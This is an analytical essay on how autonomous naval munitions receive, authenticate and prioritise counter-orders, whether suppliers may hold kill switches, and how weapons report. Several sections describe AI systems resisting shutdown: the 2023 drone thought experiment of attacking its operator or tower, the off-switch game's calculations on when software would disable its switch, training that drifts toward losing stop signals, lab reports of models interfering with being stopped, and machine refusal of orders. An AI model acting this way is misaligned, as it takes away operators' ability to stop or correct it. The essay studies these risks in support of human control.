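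Armed forces often change orders in pieces. A "fragmentary order" states only what is new and leaves the rest of the original order in force. This saves time on the radio, but one line of an order may depend on another. For example, a commander may have chosen a particular radar signal as the target description because no neutral ship in the original patrol box used it. If a neutral coastguard uses the same radar 10 km farther east, moving the box there makes the description unsafe, even though its wording hasn't changed. Jamming can also stop the change from reaching some of the munitions. If seven receive it and five don't, the patrol splits between two overlapping boxes, and the operator needs to know which munitions are in which group.

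### What guideline G5 settles

Under the Defence Ethics Committee's guideline G5, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it. The Committee reasons that military leaders answer for armed engagements and could hardly do so if somebody else had changed the targets. The guideline also directs the command to evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions systematically. Commanders need this evaluation to give good counter-orders, because without knowing what the first munition hit, they have little basis for deciding whether the others should continue.

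The word "only" excludes manufacturers, other machines and the weapon's own software. Taken literally, it would also exclude the automatic shutdown that de Boisboissel wants when software detects an unexpected danger. The sensible reading is that a commander who wrote the shutdown into the employment framework has already made that decision, and the software carries it out later.

G5 mentions targets and cancellation but not area or time, which the Committee covers through its rules on frameworks. Under Guideline G18, commanders may modify an assigned mission, but they must follow a regulated technical and operational process to change a weapon's "field of employment". Moving the box over open sea is presumably a modification. Sending the munitions up a river to hunt patrol boats would probably be a new field of employment, which a commander shouldn't be able to order by radio mid-mission.

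Fleet headquarters, the patrol's commander and the operator all belong to the chain of command, but guideline G5 doesn't rank them or settle whose order prevails if they disagree.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

The law sometimes requires a counter-order. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital ship does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The enemy frigate that stopped to rescue the ferry's passengers is a military objective, but with several hundred civilians aboard, the harm would probably be excessive. Suspending would be enough, because the attack could resume once the passengers had left.

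The article doesn't specify to whom the problem must become apparent, which matters when the munitions are out of contact. On a narrow reading, the duty binds only people who learn of the problem and can act on it. Britain took this view when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Suppose the patrol's munitions have no receivers, and a commander learns at 11:20 that one is approaching a hospital ship. On this reading, the commander breaks no rule by failing to call it off.

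A critic can object that this lets a state escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can contact. On a wider reading, somebody must be able to watch and intervene for as long as the attack lasts, so an attacker who gives up that ability has already failed to comply. But that reading would outlaw ordinary artillery shells, and states don't interpret the protocol that way.

Lawyers can also disagree about how long an attack lasts. The duty covers little more than the final 40 seconds if every dive is a separate attack, but up to two hours if the attack begins with the launch. The second view fits the patrol better, since people may make no further decisions after the launch.

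The narrow reading is closer to the text, but another part of Article 57 requires those who plan attacks to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. A commander who had munitions with receivers but chose to launch ones without them would need a good reason. The lack of a link may excuse the commander's inaction at 11:20 but not the launch at ten.

The British wording also creates a problem inside the chain of command. If only headquarters may cancel, an operator who sees a ferry's cabin windows on the screen can stop the attack but isn't authorized to. A 40-second final run is too short to consult headquarters, which hasn't seen the ferry, and wait for an answer. A navy should therefore let the operator stop any attack, whoever ordered it.

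### Proof of who is giving the order

Before a munition acts on a counter-order, its software must verify that the order came from someone entitled to give it. The usual tool is a digital signature. The sender's computer combines the text of the order with a secret key to produce a long number, which the munition checks with a matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures, so an enemy who recovers a failed munition from the sea can't use its key to forge orders to the other eleven. If all the munitions and the console shared one secret key instead, an enemy who captured a single munition could forge orders to the rest.

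A valid signature doesn't prove that an order is new. An enemy could record Monday's order extending a patrol and retransmit it on Tuesday. To prevent this, each message can carry a mission number and a serial number, and the software can reject any message that is from another mission or that it has already received.

A signature also doesn't prove who is using the console. Enemy sailors who capture the operator's ship get its console and perhaps its signing key, so headquarters needs a way to cancel that key. Signatures are also useless against someone who has altered the munition's software. The Committee's examples include "backdoors" in machine-learning software, which are hidden ways of making it misbehave.

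### A standard that ranks controllers

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), a set of standard messages for robots, already includes a way to rank controllers. It began as a US defence project, and the engineering association SAE International now publishes it. Under its access control rules, a controller that wants exclusive control of a robot sends a request with an authority code from 0 to 255. If nobody has control, the robot can grant the request, and it then ignores commands from everyone else. A later request with a higher code takes control from the current holder, while one with an equal or lower code fails.

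If headquarters had code 200 and the patrol's operator had code 100, headquarters could always take over. The rule determines who has control, regardless of which order is better, so the munitions would then ignore an ordinary command from the operator to spare a ferry. JAUS has a separate emergency message, and a navy using the standard would need to make sure the operator could still send it. Because the code is only a number in a message, the ranking is also only as reliable as the proof of who sent it.

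### Two orders that arrive in the wrong order

Suppose the munitions carry enough fuel for an extra half hour. At 11:40 the operator, with the commander's permission, extends the mission to 12:30 because the convoy is late, but jamming delays the message. At 11:42 headquarters cancels the mission because the government has agreed a ceasefire. The cancellation travels by satellite and arrives at 11:43, and the munitions turn towards a disposal point 15 km north of the box, at least five minutes away. They are still flying there when the extension arrives at 11:45.

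If the software acts on the latest message it has received, all twelve munitions turn round and hunt ships until half past twelve, while headquarters believes that it has ended the mission. "Latest order wins" therefore has to refer to when a person gave each order, not when it arrived, and this requires clocks that agree. If the operator's clock is three minutes fast, the extension is stamped 11:43 and overrides the cancellation of 11:42.

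Even with perfect clocks, the latest order isn't always the best-informed one. The operator may stop the attacks at 11:40 after seeing a ferry the munitions had misidentified, and headquarters may extend the mission two minutes later without knowing about the ferry. "Highest rank wins" also gives the wrong result here, because headquarters outranks the operator. That rule is still useful for deciding whether the patrol should continue, since headquarters hears of a ceasefire first.

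The rule "the more restrictive order wins" gives the right result in both cases, but it means a stop can never end. An operator who cancels a patrol by mistake cannot restore it a minute later, because the order to resume is less restrictive than the cancellation.

| Conflict | Latest order wins (by time sent) | Highest rank wins | More restrictive order wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator extends at 11:40, headquarters cancels at 11:42 | Mission ends | Mission ends | Mission ends |
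| Operator stops attacks over a ferry at 11:40, headquarters extends at 11:42 | Attacks resume | Attacks resume | Attacks stay stopped |
| Operator cancels by mistake at 11:40, corrects it at 11:41 | Mission continues | No answer, since the rank is equal | Mission ends |

Sometimes neither order is more restrictive. If headquarters moves the box 10 km east and the commander moves it 10 km west, the munitions could attack only what both orders allow. The two new boxes do not overlap, so the munitions would attack nothing. This is safe, but it leaves the convoy without protection until somebody reconciles the orders.

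For the patrol, the best rule seems to be that any authorised person can stop an attack at once, but only the person who stopped it, or a superior, can lift the stop. The order lifting it must name the stop it removes. The operator's delayed extension would fail because it doesn't mention the cancellation. Headquarters couldn't restart the attacks without at least learning that the operator had stopped them, and an operator could correct a mistaken stop. Orders that extend or widen a mission should also expire if they arrive too late, while an order to stop should remain valid for the whole mission.

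A ship's missile defences again need a different rule. The captain, who is on board and shares the danger, should be able to overrule a stop order immediately.

### Should a supplier hold a switch?

The company that makes a weapon or its software could also keep a way to stop it, but that would give an enemy one more system to break into, and the company doesn't know what the munitions are protecting. If it discovers at 10:30, before anyone in the navy knows, that a recent update makes the munitions confuse two radar signals, it can telephone the command, which can then give the counter-order.

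G5 rules out a supplier's switch because only the chain of command may cancel a mission. In G19 the Committee also asks France to retain national sovereignty over the technology used in critical functions, including its production and maintenance. This addresses less obvious ways a supplier could exert control, such as withholding repairs, training its software to refuse certain tasks, or forbidding certain uses in the contract.

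### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute about such contract terms reached the American courts in 2026. Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that produces text and can carry out tasks with software tools. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

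Anthropic's reason for the first restriction was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

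Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions.

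That call is the Pentagon's best argument. A restriction agreed beforehand resembles a limit in a weapon's specification, and a commander can account for it when planning. A company that grants or refuses exceptions during an operation is much closer to being part of the chain of command. But the only evidence the court cites for this proposal is Michael's own account, which describes a way to relax a restriction, not a power to stop an operation.

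Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Neither side disputed that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and couldn't see what users asked it. It also couldn't enforce its restrictions by technical means. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute Hegseth had used, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

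Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, made under a second statute that covers risks from "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law doesn't require bad intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority considered it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations, partly because it had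 refused researchers' requests at one agency. In the California order's milder account of what appears to be the same incident, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. This is a very broad idea of supplier control, because every AI company trains its models. Government lawyers had argued that these models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other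 "black box" model, so if opacity is the problem, changing supplier doesn't solve it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. Both rulings stand for now, so the first designation remains blocked by the California court, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products under the second.

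### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's position a general policy while the lawsuits were under way. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. They may grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it.

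The clause does not make clear whether the words about government approval apply only to modifications or also to disabling. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies prior approval to all of these acts. On that reading, a supplier could keep a stop switch if the government agreed to it beforehand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises the clause as a ban on "kill switches", but the clause restricts only companies and adversaries, so it does not affect a commander's power to recall the patrol.

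The clause applies more clearly to a remote switch than to the Anthropic dispute. A company that can't access a deployed model has no technical means of disabling it, although an official could argue that a contractual ban "prevents use" for the forbidden purposes. It is just as unclear whether training a model to decline some tasks counts as preventing use.

A supplier could also cut a commander off from a weapon without interfering with the weapon's AI. The clause protects "an AI system", and a satellite service that carries counter-orders may not count as one. If the operator switched off the satellite service at 11:41, the patrol's software would keep working, but headquarters' cancellation at 11:42 would not arrive.

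## Whether a machine could refuse or resist an order to stop

A munition can fail to stop even when an authorized person's order reaches it in time. Its designers may have programmed the software to refuse certain orders. A part or a program may have failed. Or the software may be pursuing an objective that it would achieve less well if stopped. All three look like disobedience from the operator's console, but they need different remedies.

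### A duty to refuse

In *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, Sergio (2026) counts the superior's power to give orders and the subordinate's duty to carry them out among the rules that make armed forces efficient. But according to a teaching text from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), soldiers who carry out an illegal order commit a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it illegal. They must refuse such an order out of a higher loyalty to their state and its laws.

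If a munition takes over a gunner's work, perhaps its software should also refuse the orders a gunner would refuse. The law treats a weapon as a thing, so the munition itself can't owe a duty, but its designers could still program it to refuse. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that they should, at least for future machines far more capable than today's. People carry out unlawful orders partly because they fear a court martial or being branded cowards by their comrades, and a machine has neither fear. Grimal and Pollard want software to check each order in stages. It would verify who sent the order, whether the target is military, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether people had taken the practicable precautions, and then check the order against other law and national rules of engagement.

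They propose three grades of refusal for an order that fails a check. In *passive refusal*, the software reports what is wrong and lets the person give a similar order again. In *active refusal*, it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar ones. In *preventative refusal*, it also blocks similar orders from then on.

One of their examples is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. They suggest that their checks might have detected the airliner's identification signal and prevented the launch. This is plausible, since the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the aircraft as climbing while crew members reported it descending. But a machine's veto helps only when its information is better than the crew's, and in the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado, the computer misclassified the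 aircraft.

A commander can't rely on an order that the software may refuse, so every power of refusal takes some control away from people. But a weapon that never refuses removes a check that soldiers now provide by refusing orders. *Stopping killer robots and other future threats* (Payne, 2015) quotes a warning that a dictator whose troops would not attack the population could use autonomous weapons to do it.

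Grimal and Pollard conclude that a machine should sometimes be able to override the chain of command, but they waver on how far it should go. In their nuclear launch scenario, they prefer passive refusal, in which the machine warns the commander but leaves the decision to people. In their conclusion, they say the machine should abort the launch if any check indicates a problem.

Designers would also have to choose whose idea of an unlawful order to use. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war unlawful. An American court did not accept his argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A year earlier, a German major had refused to work on a software project that might have supported the same war, and a court acquitted him because German law protected his freedom of conscience. Grimal and Pollard expect programmers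 to build such national differences into machines, so munitions from two allied countries could respond differently to the same order.

A munition that refuses an order under a rule its designers or commanders approved is following an earlier human instruction over a later one. Armed forces already have to decide which of two conflicting human orders prevails, and they can settle this kind of conflict in advance too.

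### Declining to fire but never declining to stop

One way out of the dilemma is to let a weapon decline to attack but require it always to accept an authorised order to stop. If a munition wrongly declines to attack a frigate, the commander may lose a target, but if it wrongly declines to stop, it may sink a neutral ship. The law also tends to support this rule, because an order to attack can easily be criminal, while an order to stop attacking rarely is. Under Article 44 of the Lieber Code, the rules issued to the Union armies in 1863, a soldier who was committing violence against inhabitants of an invaded country and disobeyed a superior's order to abstain could lawfully be killed on the spot by that superior.

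The rule needs a careful definition of stopping. It should cover only orders, or parts of orders, that take away permission to attack. A commander could order the patrol to "stop excluding listed hospital ships", which sounds like a restriction but adds targets. "Stop searching and hit the nearest vessel" is an order to attack, even though it begins with "stop". The rule also shouldn't specify how the munition comes down. If the operator disables a munition directly above a lifeboat and the software flies it on for five seconds before dropping it into the sea, that still counts as stopping, provided that the software cancelled the attack at once.

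Missile defence is a harder case. Suppose a missile is ten seconds from a ship and an officer, mistaking it for a friendly helicopter, orders the gun to stop. If the gun stops, the crew may die. But a gun allowed to ignore the order whenever its software classifies the target with high confidence would also keep firing at a real helicopter that the software had misclassified. The order means that the officer doubts the classification, so that same classification can't justify continuing to fire. Only another person, such as the captain, should be able to overrule a mistaken stop order.

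The other half of the rule, that a weapon may decline to fire, has drawbacks too. A convoy may be relying on the patrol, and commanders can't plan around a weapon that might refuse for reasons they didn't foresee. The federal appeals court in Washington took a similar fear seriously when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Passive refusal limits the harm because a commander who is sure of the order can repeat it, losing only a few seconds. For a few fixed prohibitions, such as attacks on listed hospital ships, the software could prompt a second officer to confirm.

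A determined war criminal would repeat the order or find a willing second officer. A tyrant who controls the army can have preventative refusal removed, because the tyrant also controls the people who maintain the software. Refusal by machines is therefore useful against mistakes but a poor guard against governments, and it doesn't replace soldiers who refuse orders.

### Faults that look like disobedience

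Grimal and Pollard compare their refusing machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. They call such overriding "nothing but a positive", but also note that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 MAX fleet in 2019. In two crashes that killed 346 people, the software received a false reading from a sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. It must have seemed to the crews that the aircraft was fighting them, but the software had no such aim. A rule kept switching it back on in response to the false reading.

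A munition could fail to stop because of similarly ordinary faults. The receiver might pick up the signal after the program that should act on it has frozen, or an update might have changed the message format so that the munition no longer recognises the console's command. The standard remedy is a second route for the stop command, such as a small circuit that disarms the warhead without using the targeting computer. If each route fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same attempt once in a million.

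It is difficult to make the two routes independent, because they may share a battery or an antenna, and all twelve munitions may share the same defect. But a fault such as a frozen program won't adapt by finding the second circuit and disabling it. Software that can plan around obstacles might do so if stopping would keep it from achieving its objective, so engineers can no longer assume that the second route will fail independently of the first.

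### The drone story of 2023

The best-known example of such software is a fictional drone that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. In the Society's summary, reproduced by Willison (2023), training had "reinforced" the destruction of the sites as the preferred outcome, so the drone's software treated a no-go as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. Gizmodo quotes Hamilton as saying that the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower instead.

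The drone story was a thought experiment, not a test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the idea came from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton maintained that one could see the outcome was plausible without running the experiment, but the story can only serve as an argument about what a drone might do, not as evidence of how any drone has behaved.

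The argument assumes software that earns points for destroyed sites and none for obedience, can work out that the operator's no-go loses it points, and can attack things other than missile sites. But if the drone needs a "go" before each attack, killing the operator leaves nobody to give one, and the drone earns no more points. Attacking the operator or the tower would raise its score only if silence counted as permission. If permission lapsed unless renewed, the drone would have no reason to silence its operator. The same rule protects ships when an enemy jams the link.

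Software that needs a "go" to earn its points might still earn more by sending the operator misleading pictures. The trainers in the story have the same problem, because when they penalise one bad act, the software finds another. A more promising approach is to have the software treat a "no-go" as information about the target rather than as an obstacle.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out mathematically when this approach succeeds. In their model, a robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the proposed action would be.

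Suppose the robot is a munition deciding whether to attack a ship. Its software gives a probability of 0.7 that the ship is an enemy frigate, in which case the attack is worth +10 to the commander, and 0.3 that it is neutral, in which case the attack is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. These figures are not from the paper.

Acting alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Deferring to a faultless human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

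The human allows the good attack and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 6 more. A munition built to maximise this value would not interfere with its off switch. It would still have a reason to avoid lightning, which might also switch it off but carries no information about the ship.

Real operators make mistakes. If the human errs with probability *e*, either by stopping a good attack or by allowing a bad one, then:

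Deferring: 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.3 × (−20) × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

Deferring is better than acting alone as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If an operator fails to stop a fifth of the bad attacks and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones, deferring is worth 5.45, well above the value of acting alone. In the drone experiments where a robot gave random advice, people's accuracy fell to about 50%. Deferring to a supervisor with that accuracy would be worth 0.5, less than acting alone.

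The result also depends on how confident the software is.

| Probability that the attack is right | Acting alone | Deferring to a faultless human | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A machine that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring to a human, even a faultless one, and it loses something if the human might err. This is true whether or not the certainty is justified. Software that is 99% confident an attack is right, when the evidence supports only 70%, has almost as little reason to leave its off switch working as software whose 99% confidence is justified.

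Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to represent uncertainty accurately rather than maximise it, because a machine that is as uncertain as possible does little useful work. The loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. Their model also covers only a single decision, in which the human is the only source of information. If the munition could learn more from another sensor, it might do better by disabling the switch, taking a second look and then deciding. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and calls the original paper's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

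A deeper problem for military use is that the machine defers only to people it rates as competent enough. The original paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. That is sensible for the car, but a chain of command can't work that way. If an operator stops a patrol because of a ceasefire that isn't in the software's data, the software may classify the order as a mistake, but it must obey anyway. Well-calibrated uncertainty would make resistance less likely, but a person's right to stop a weapon shouldn't depend on how competent the weapon rates them.

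### Present weapons and language-model agents

The off-switch game doesn't model most present weapons. The patrol's software compares signals with a stored description and computes a flight path. It assigns no value to sinking a frigate and doesn't predict what the operator will do, so it has no reason to interfere with the link. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and is a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, describes how they work as "no evil intent, no self-awareness; just complex calculations" in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The game is therefore no evidence that a Phalanx or a Harpy would resist its crew. It is also no reason to expect that either will stop when told to, because that depends on working receivers and sound software. The main concern with these weapons is that one of those will fail.

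Weapons that learn by trial and error in a simulator need more care. If the simulator gives points for hits, and a simulated stop signal prevents a hit, training could favour flight paths where the signal tends not to arrive, such as those that run low behind a headland. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the munition reasoning about its operator. Designers can reduce the risk by not scoring an interrupted attack as a failure, and testers can check whether the trained munition loses its link more often than its routes would explain.

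Agents built on language models such as Claude, which US defence agencies have used, come closer to the robot in the game. Such an agent can work towards a goal over many steps and read a message that would end its task. In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with attempts to stop them. The game can't predict when a given model would do so, because nobody assigns the model explicit values like the robot's +10 and −20. The model's behaviour comes from training, and its stated confidence may not reliably indicate how it will act.

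An agent could affect whether people can stop a munition even if it doesn't steer it. Suppose the navy installs an agent on the patrol's console to plan searches, summarise sightings and pass the operator's messages to the munitions. The stop order then passes through software that is also tasked with completing the search. It would be safer to wire the operator's stop button directly to the transmitter, on equipment the agent can't reconfigure, and to let only a person renew the munitions' permission to attack.

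## Reporting: what the machine and its commanders must report

An operator needs to know when to press the stop button, and learns this mostly from the munitions' messages. Those messages are one of several kinds of report. Suppose a munition of the sea patrol hits a ship at 10:52. During the mission it sent the operator its position and what it had found, and it stored a far more detailed record in its memory. The patrol's commander now has to tell headquarters what happened. Months later, the defence ministry may have to tell the legislature that it has such weapons and who approved them.

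Reports differ in who reads them and when they are needed. A message about a final run must arrive within 40 seconds to be useful as a warning, while investigators may not open the munition's record until a year later. A navy can also do one kind of reporting well and another badly. For example, a munition that streams video but saves nothing gives the operator a good chance to intervene but leaves investigators with very little.

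### Whose duty it is to report

De Boisboissel describes the machine as subject to "orders, counter orders and reporting", so it must do the reporting itself. The Defence Ethics Committee gives that duty to people, and its definition of a partially autonomous weapon includes safeguards that keep the command from giving up two "essential duties", situation assessment and reporting. The committee defines situation assessment as the reasoning a commander uses to weigh everything that affects the military situation and decide how to accomplish the mission.

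De Boisboissel's version requires sensors, a transmitter and a message format that the console can read, all of which engineers can check on a test range. Under the Committee's version, a person must work out what happened, tell the superior level and answer for the account. A navy couldn't meet that duty by automatically forwarding the munitions' messages to headquarters, even if every message were accurate.

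In the attack at 10:52, the munition's last message is "enemy frigate, 97% confidence", which means only that the software found a close match for the named radar signal. If the commander copies the message into the report, headquarters will believe that the patrol has hit an enemy frigate. A careful commander would instead report that a munition had hit a ship emitting the signal, that nobody had confirmed the ship's identity, and that an aircraft was on its way to look.

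The two versions are compatible. The Committee lists reporting among the functions in which automation can support people before they take a critical decision, and a commander whose patrol sent nothing back could report little except the time of launch. Problems arise when software also writes the commander's report. If an AI agent on the console summarises the munitions' messages and an officer signs the summary without reading it, the command has given up its duty even though headquarters receives a report.

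A weapon's designers probably can't prevent this. They could make the console ask for the officer's own assessment of each attack before it displays the software's. But in drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people who had already given their own judgement often dropped it when a robot disagreed, so the console should at least save both versions.

### What a mission report should contain

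For the sea patrol, a useful report from a munition would cover these points:

- its position, with the time
- its mode, so that the operator can tell whether it may attack by itself
- the number of the last order it accepted, which shows whether it is among the munitions that a change of search area failed to reach
- the class of any target it has found, with the software's confidence in the match
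- shots, which for a munition that destroys itself means the start of its final run
- faults, including faults in its receiver
- departures from the employment framework

No munition can report the result of its own attack. Another munition circling nearby might send a picture, but otherwise the commander needs an aircraft or a ship to find out what the first one hit.

A report of "no departures" means only that the software detected none. A munition uses its own navigation to check whether it is inside the box, so if the enemy is feeding it false satellite signals, it may report no departure while searching for targets several kilometres outside. An attack on a hospital ship carrying the named radar wouldn't count as a departure either.

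The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons called for interfaces that provide "traceable feedback on system status". A sensible reading of "traceable" is that the operator can follow a status back to its cause. If the weapon reports "holding fire, no renewal received for 60 seconds" instead of just "holding fire", the operator knows to look for a jammer rather than a broken warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the current directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make informed decisions about using the weapon.

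### Twelve munitions, 8,640 messages

If each of the twelve munitions reports every ten seconds, together they send 8,640 messages in a two-hour patrol. The radio channel could probably carry that, since at an assumed 200 bytes per message the total is about 1.7 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph. But nobody can read 72 messages a minute, so the console has to show them as symbols on a map, and its designers have to choose which changes to highlight.

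A ten-second interval between reports can also be too long. With the figures used earlier, the operator had 12 seconds to spare during a 40-second final run, provided that the munition reported the start of the run at once. If the munition waits until its next scheduled message, the operator can lose up to ten of those 12 seconds. When the ship is sailing towards the munition, the operator has fewer than three seconds to spare even with an immediate report, so a scheduled one may well come too late.

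Under reporting by exception, a munition transmits only when something changes, such as when it finds a match, begins a final run or detects a fault. If each munition does this five times, the operator receives 60 messages in two hours and has time to consider each one. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a related standard for military AI, under which every anomaly in a system's logic, sensor interpretation or behaviour must produce a signal that a person can recognise, early enough to respond before the anomaly has consequences. On the earlier figures, the signal would have to reach the operator at least 28 seconds before impact to leave time for the operator to notice it and decide, and for the stop order to arrive and take effect.

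Exceptions cover only events that the designers thought to define and the sensors can detect. A munition that finds the surrendered frigate reports a match, because its data don't show the surrender. Slow changes can also go unreported. If a failing sensor lowers the software's confidence from 95% to 81% over an hour, and the alarm is set at 80%, the operator gets no warning. Silence is also ambiguous, because a munition sends no messages whether it has found nothing or crashed into the sea. A short routine message every minute would let the operator tell the two apart.

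| Reporting scheme | Messages in two hours | Distance flown between routine messages | What the operator can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 8,640 | 0.5 km | One important message among thousands |
| By exception only | About 60 | No routine messages | A lost munition, slow changes, anything the software can't detect |
| By exception, plus one routine message a minute | About 1,500 | 3 km | Anything the software can't detect, and slow changes unless the routine message includes them |

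The mixed scheme seems best for the patrol, with the start of every final run treated as an exception. The console can check the routine messages itself and alert the operator only when one fails to arrive.

Any transmission may reveal where the munition is. Two enemy ships with suitable receivers can each take a bearing on the signal, and the munition is where the bearings cross. Reporting by exception gives them fewer chances to do this, but the message the operator needs most, the one announcing a final run, may give the target up to 40 seconds' warning. A narrow beam aimed up at a satellite is harder for ships to detect than a signal sent in all directions, though it needs a better antenna. A navy that finds even this too risky can keep its munitions silent, but it should then limit them as tightly as weapons that nobody can recall.

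### Recorders and archives

One rule de Boisboissel proposed in 2016 is that the system must record every activation of autonomous mode. The record can contain just the name of the person who switched the mode on, the time and the framework in force. He wants trained military decision-makers to activate the mode, so the record identifies the person investigators should question first. The operator's console can store the record, so it survives even if the munitions are destroyed. But it doesn't show why a munition dived on one ship rather than another.

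Annett and Giordano, who work at the National Defense University in Washington but write in their own names, want a continuous archive, an auditable record of how the system functioned, its sequences of decisions and what its operators entered. Analysts would use it after an action to study events, check compliance with the law and revise tactics. The operators' entries are worth keeping even when the machine seems to be at fault. For example, Hawley and Scharre disagree about who brought the Patriot launchers to ready on 2 April 2003, and a log of each console's inputs is the normal way to settle such a question.

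Their archive suits weapons with a dependable link. They would require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets, so the sea patrol couldn't attack by itself. They also say the chain of accountability must operate "without failure at the point of engagement", but they don't discuss what happens to the archive when an enemy jams the link or the weapon blows up.

Recovering the munitions' records is the main difficulty for the patrol. A munition that hits a ship destroys its own memory, and one that finds no target drops into the sea at noon. A crash-protected recorder like an airliner's would add weight to a small weapon, and someone would have to find it on the seabed. A more practical method would be for each munition to transmit one picture and its latest radar measurements as it begins its final run. This adds to the signal the enemy might detect, but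 a few seconds of evidence about each attack are more useful to an inquiry than two hours of data about empty water.

An enemy can also recover and read records that survive. An unencrypted computer in the wreckage helped specialists work out how some Russian drones choose targets. A navy can keep its records secret with the kind of key pair that protects counter-orders from forgery. The munition encrypts its record with a public key, and only the private key, which stays ashore, can decrypt it.

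### Investigating a wrong attack

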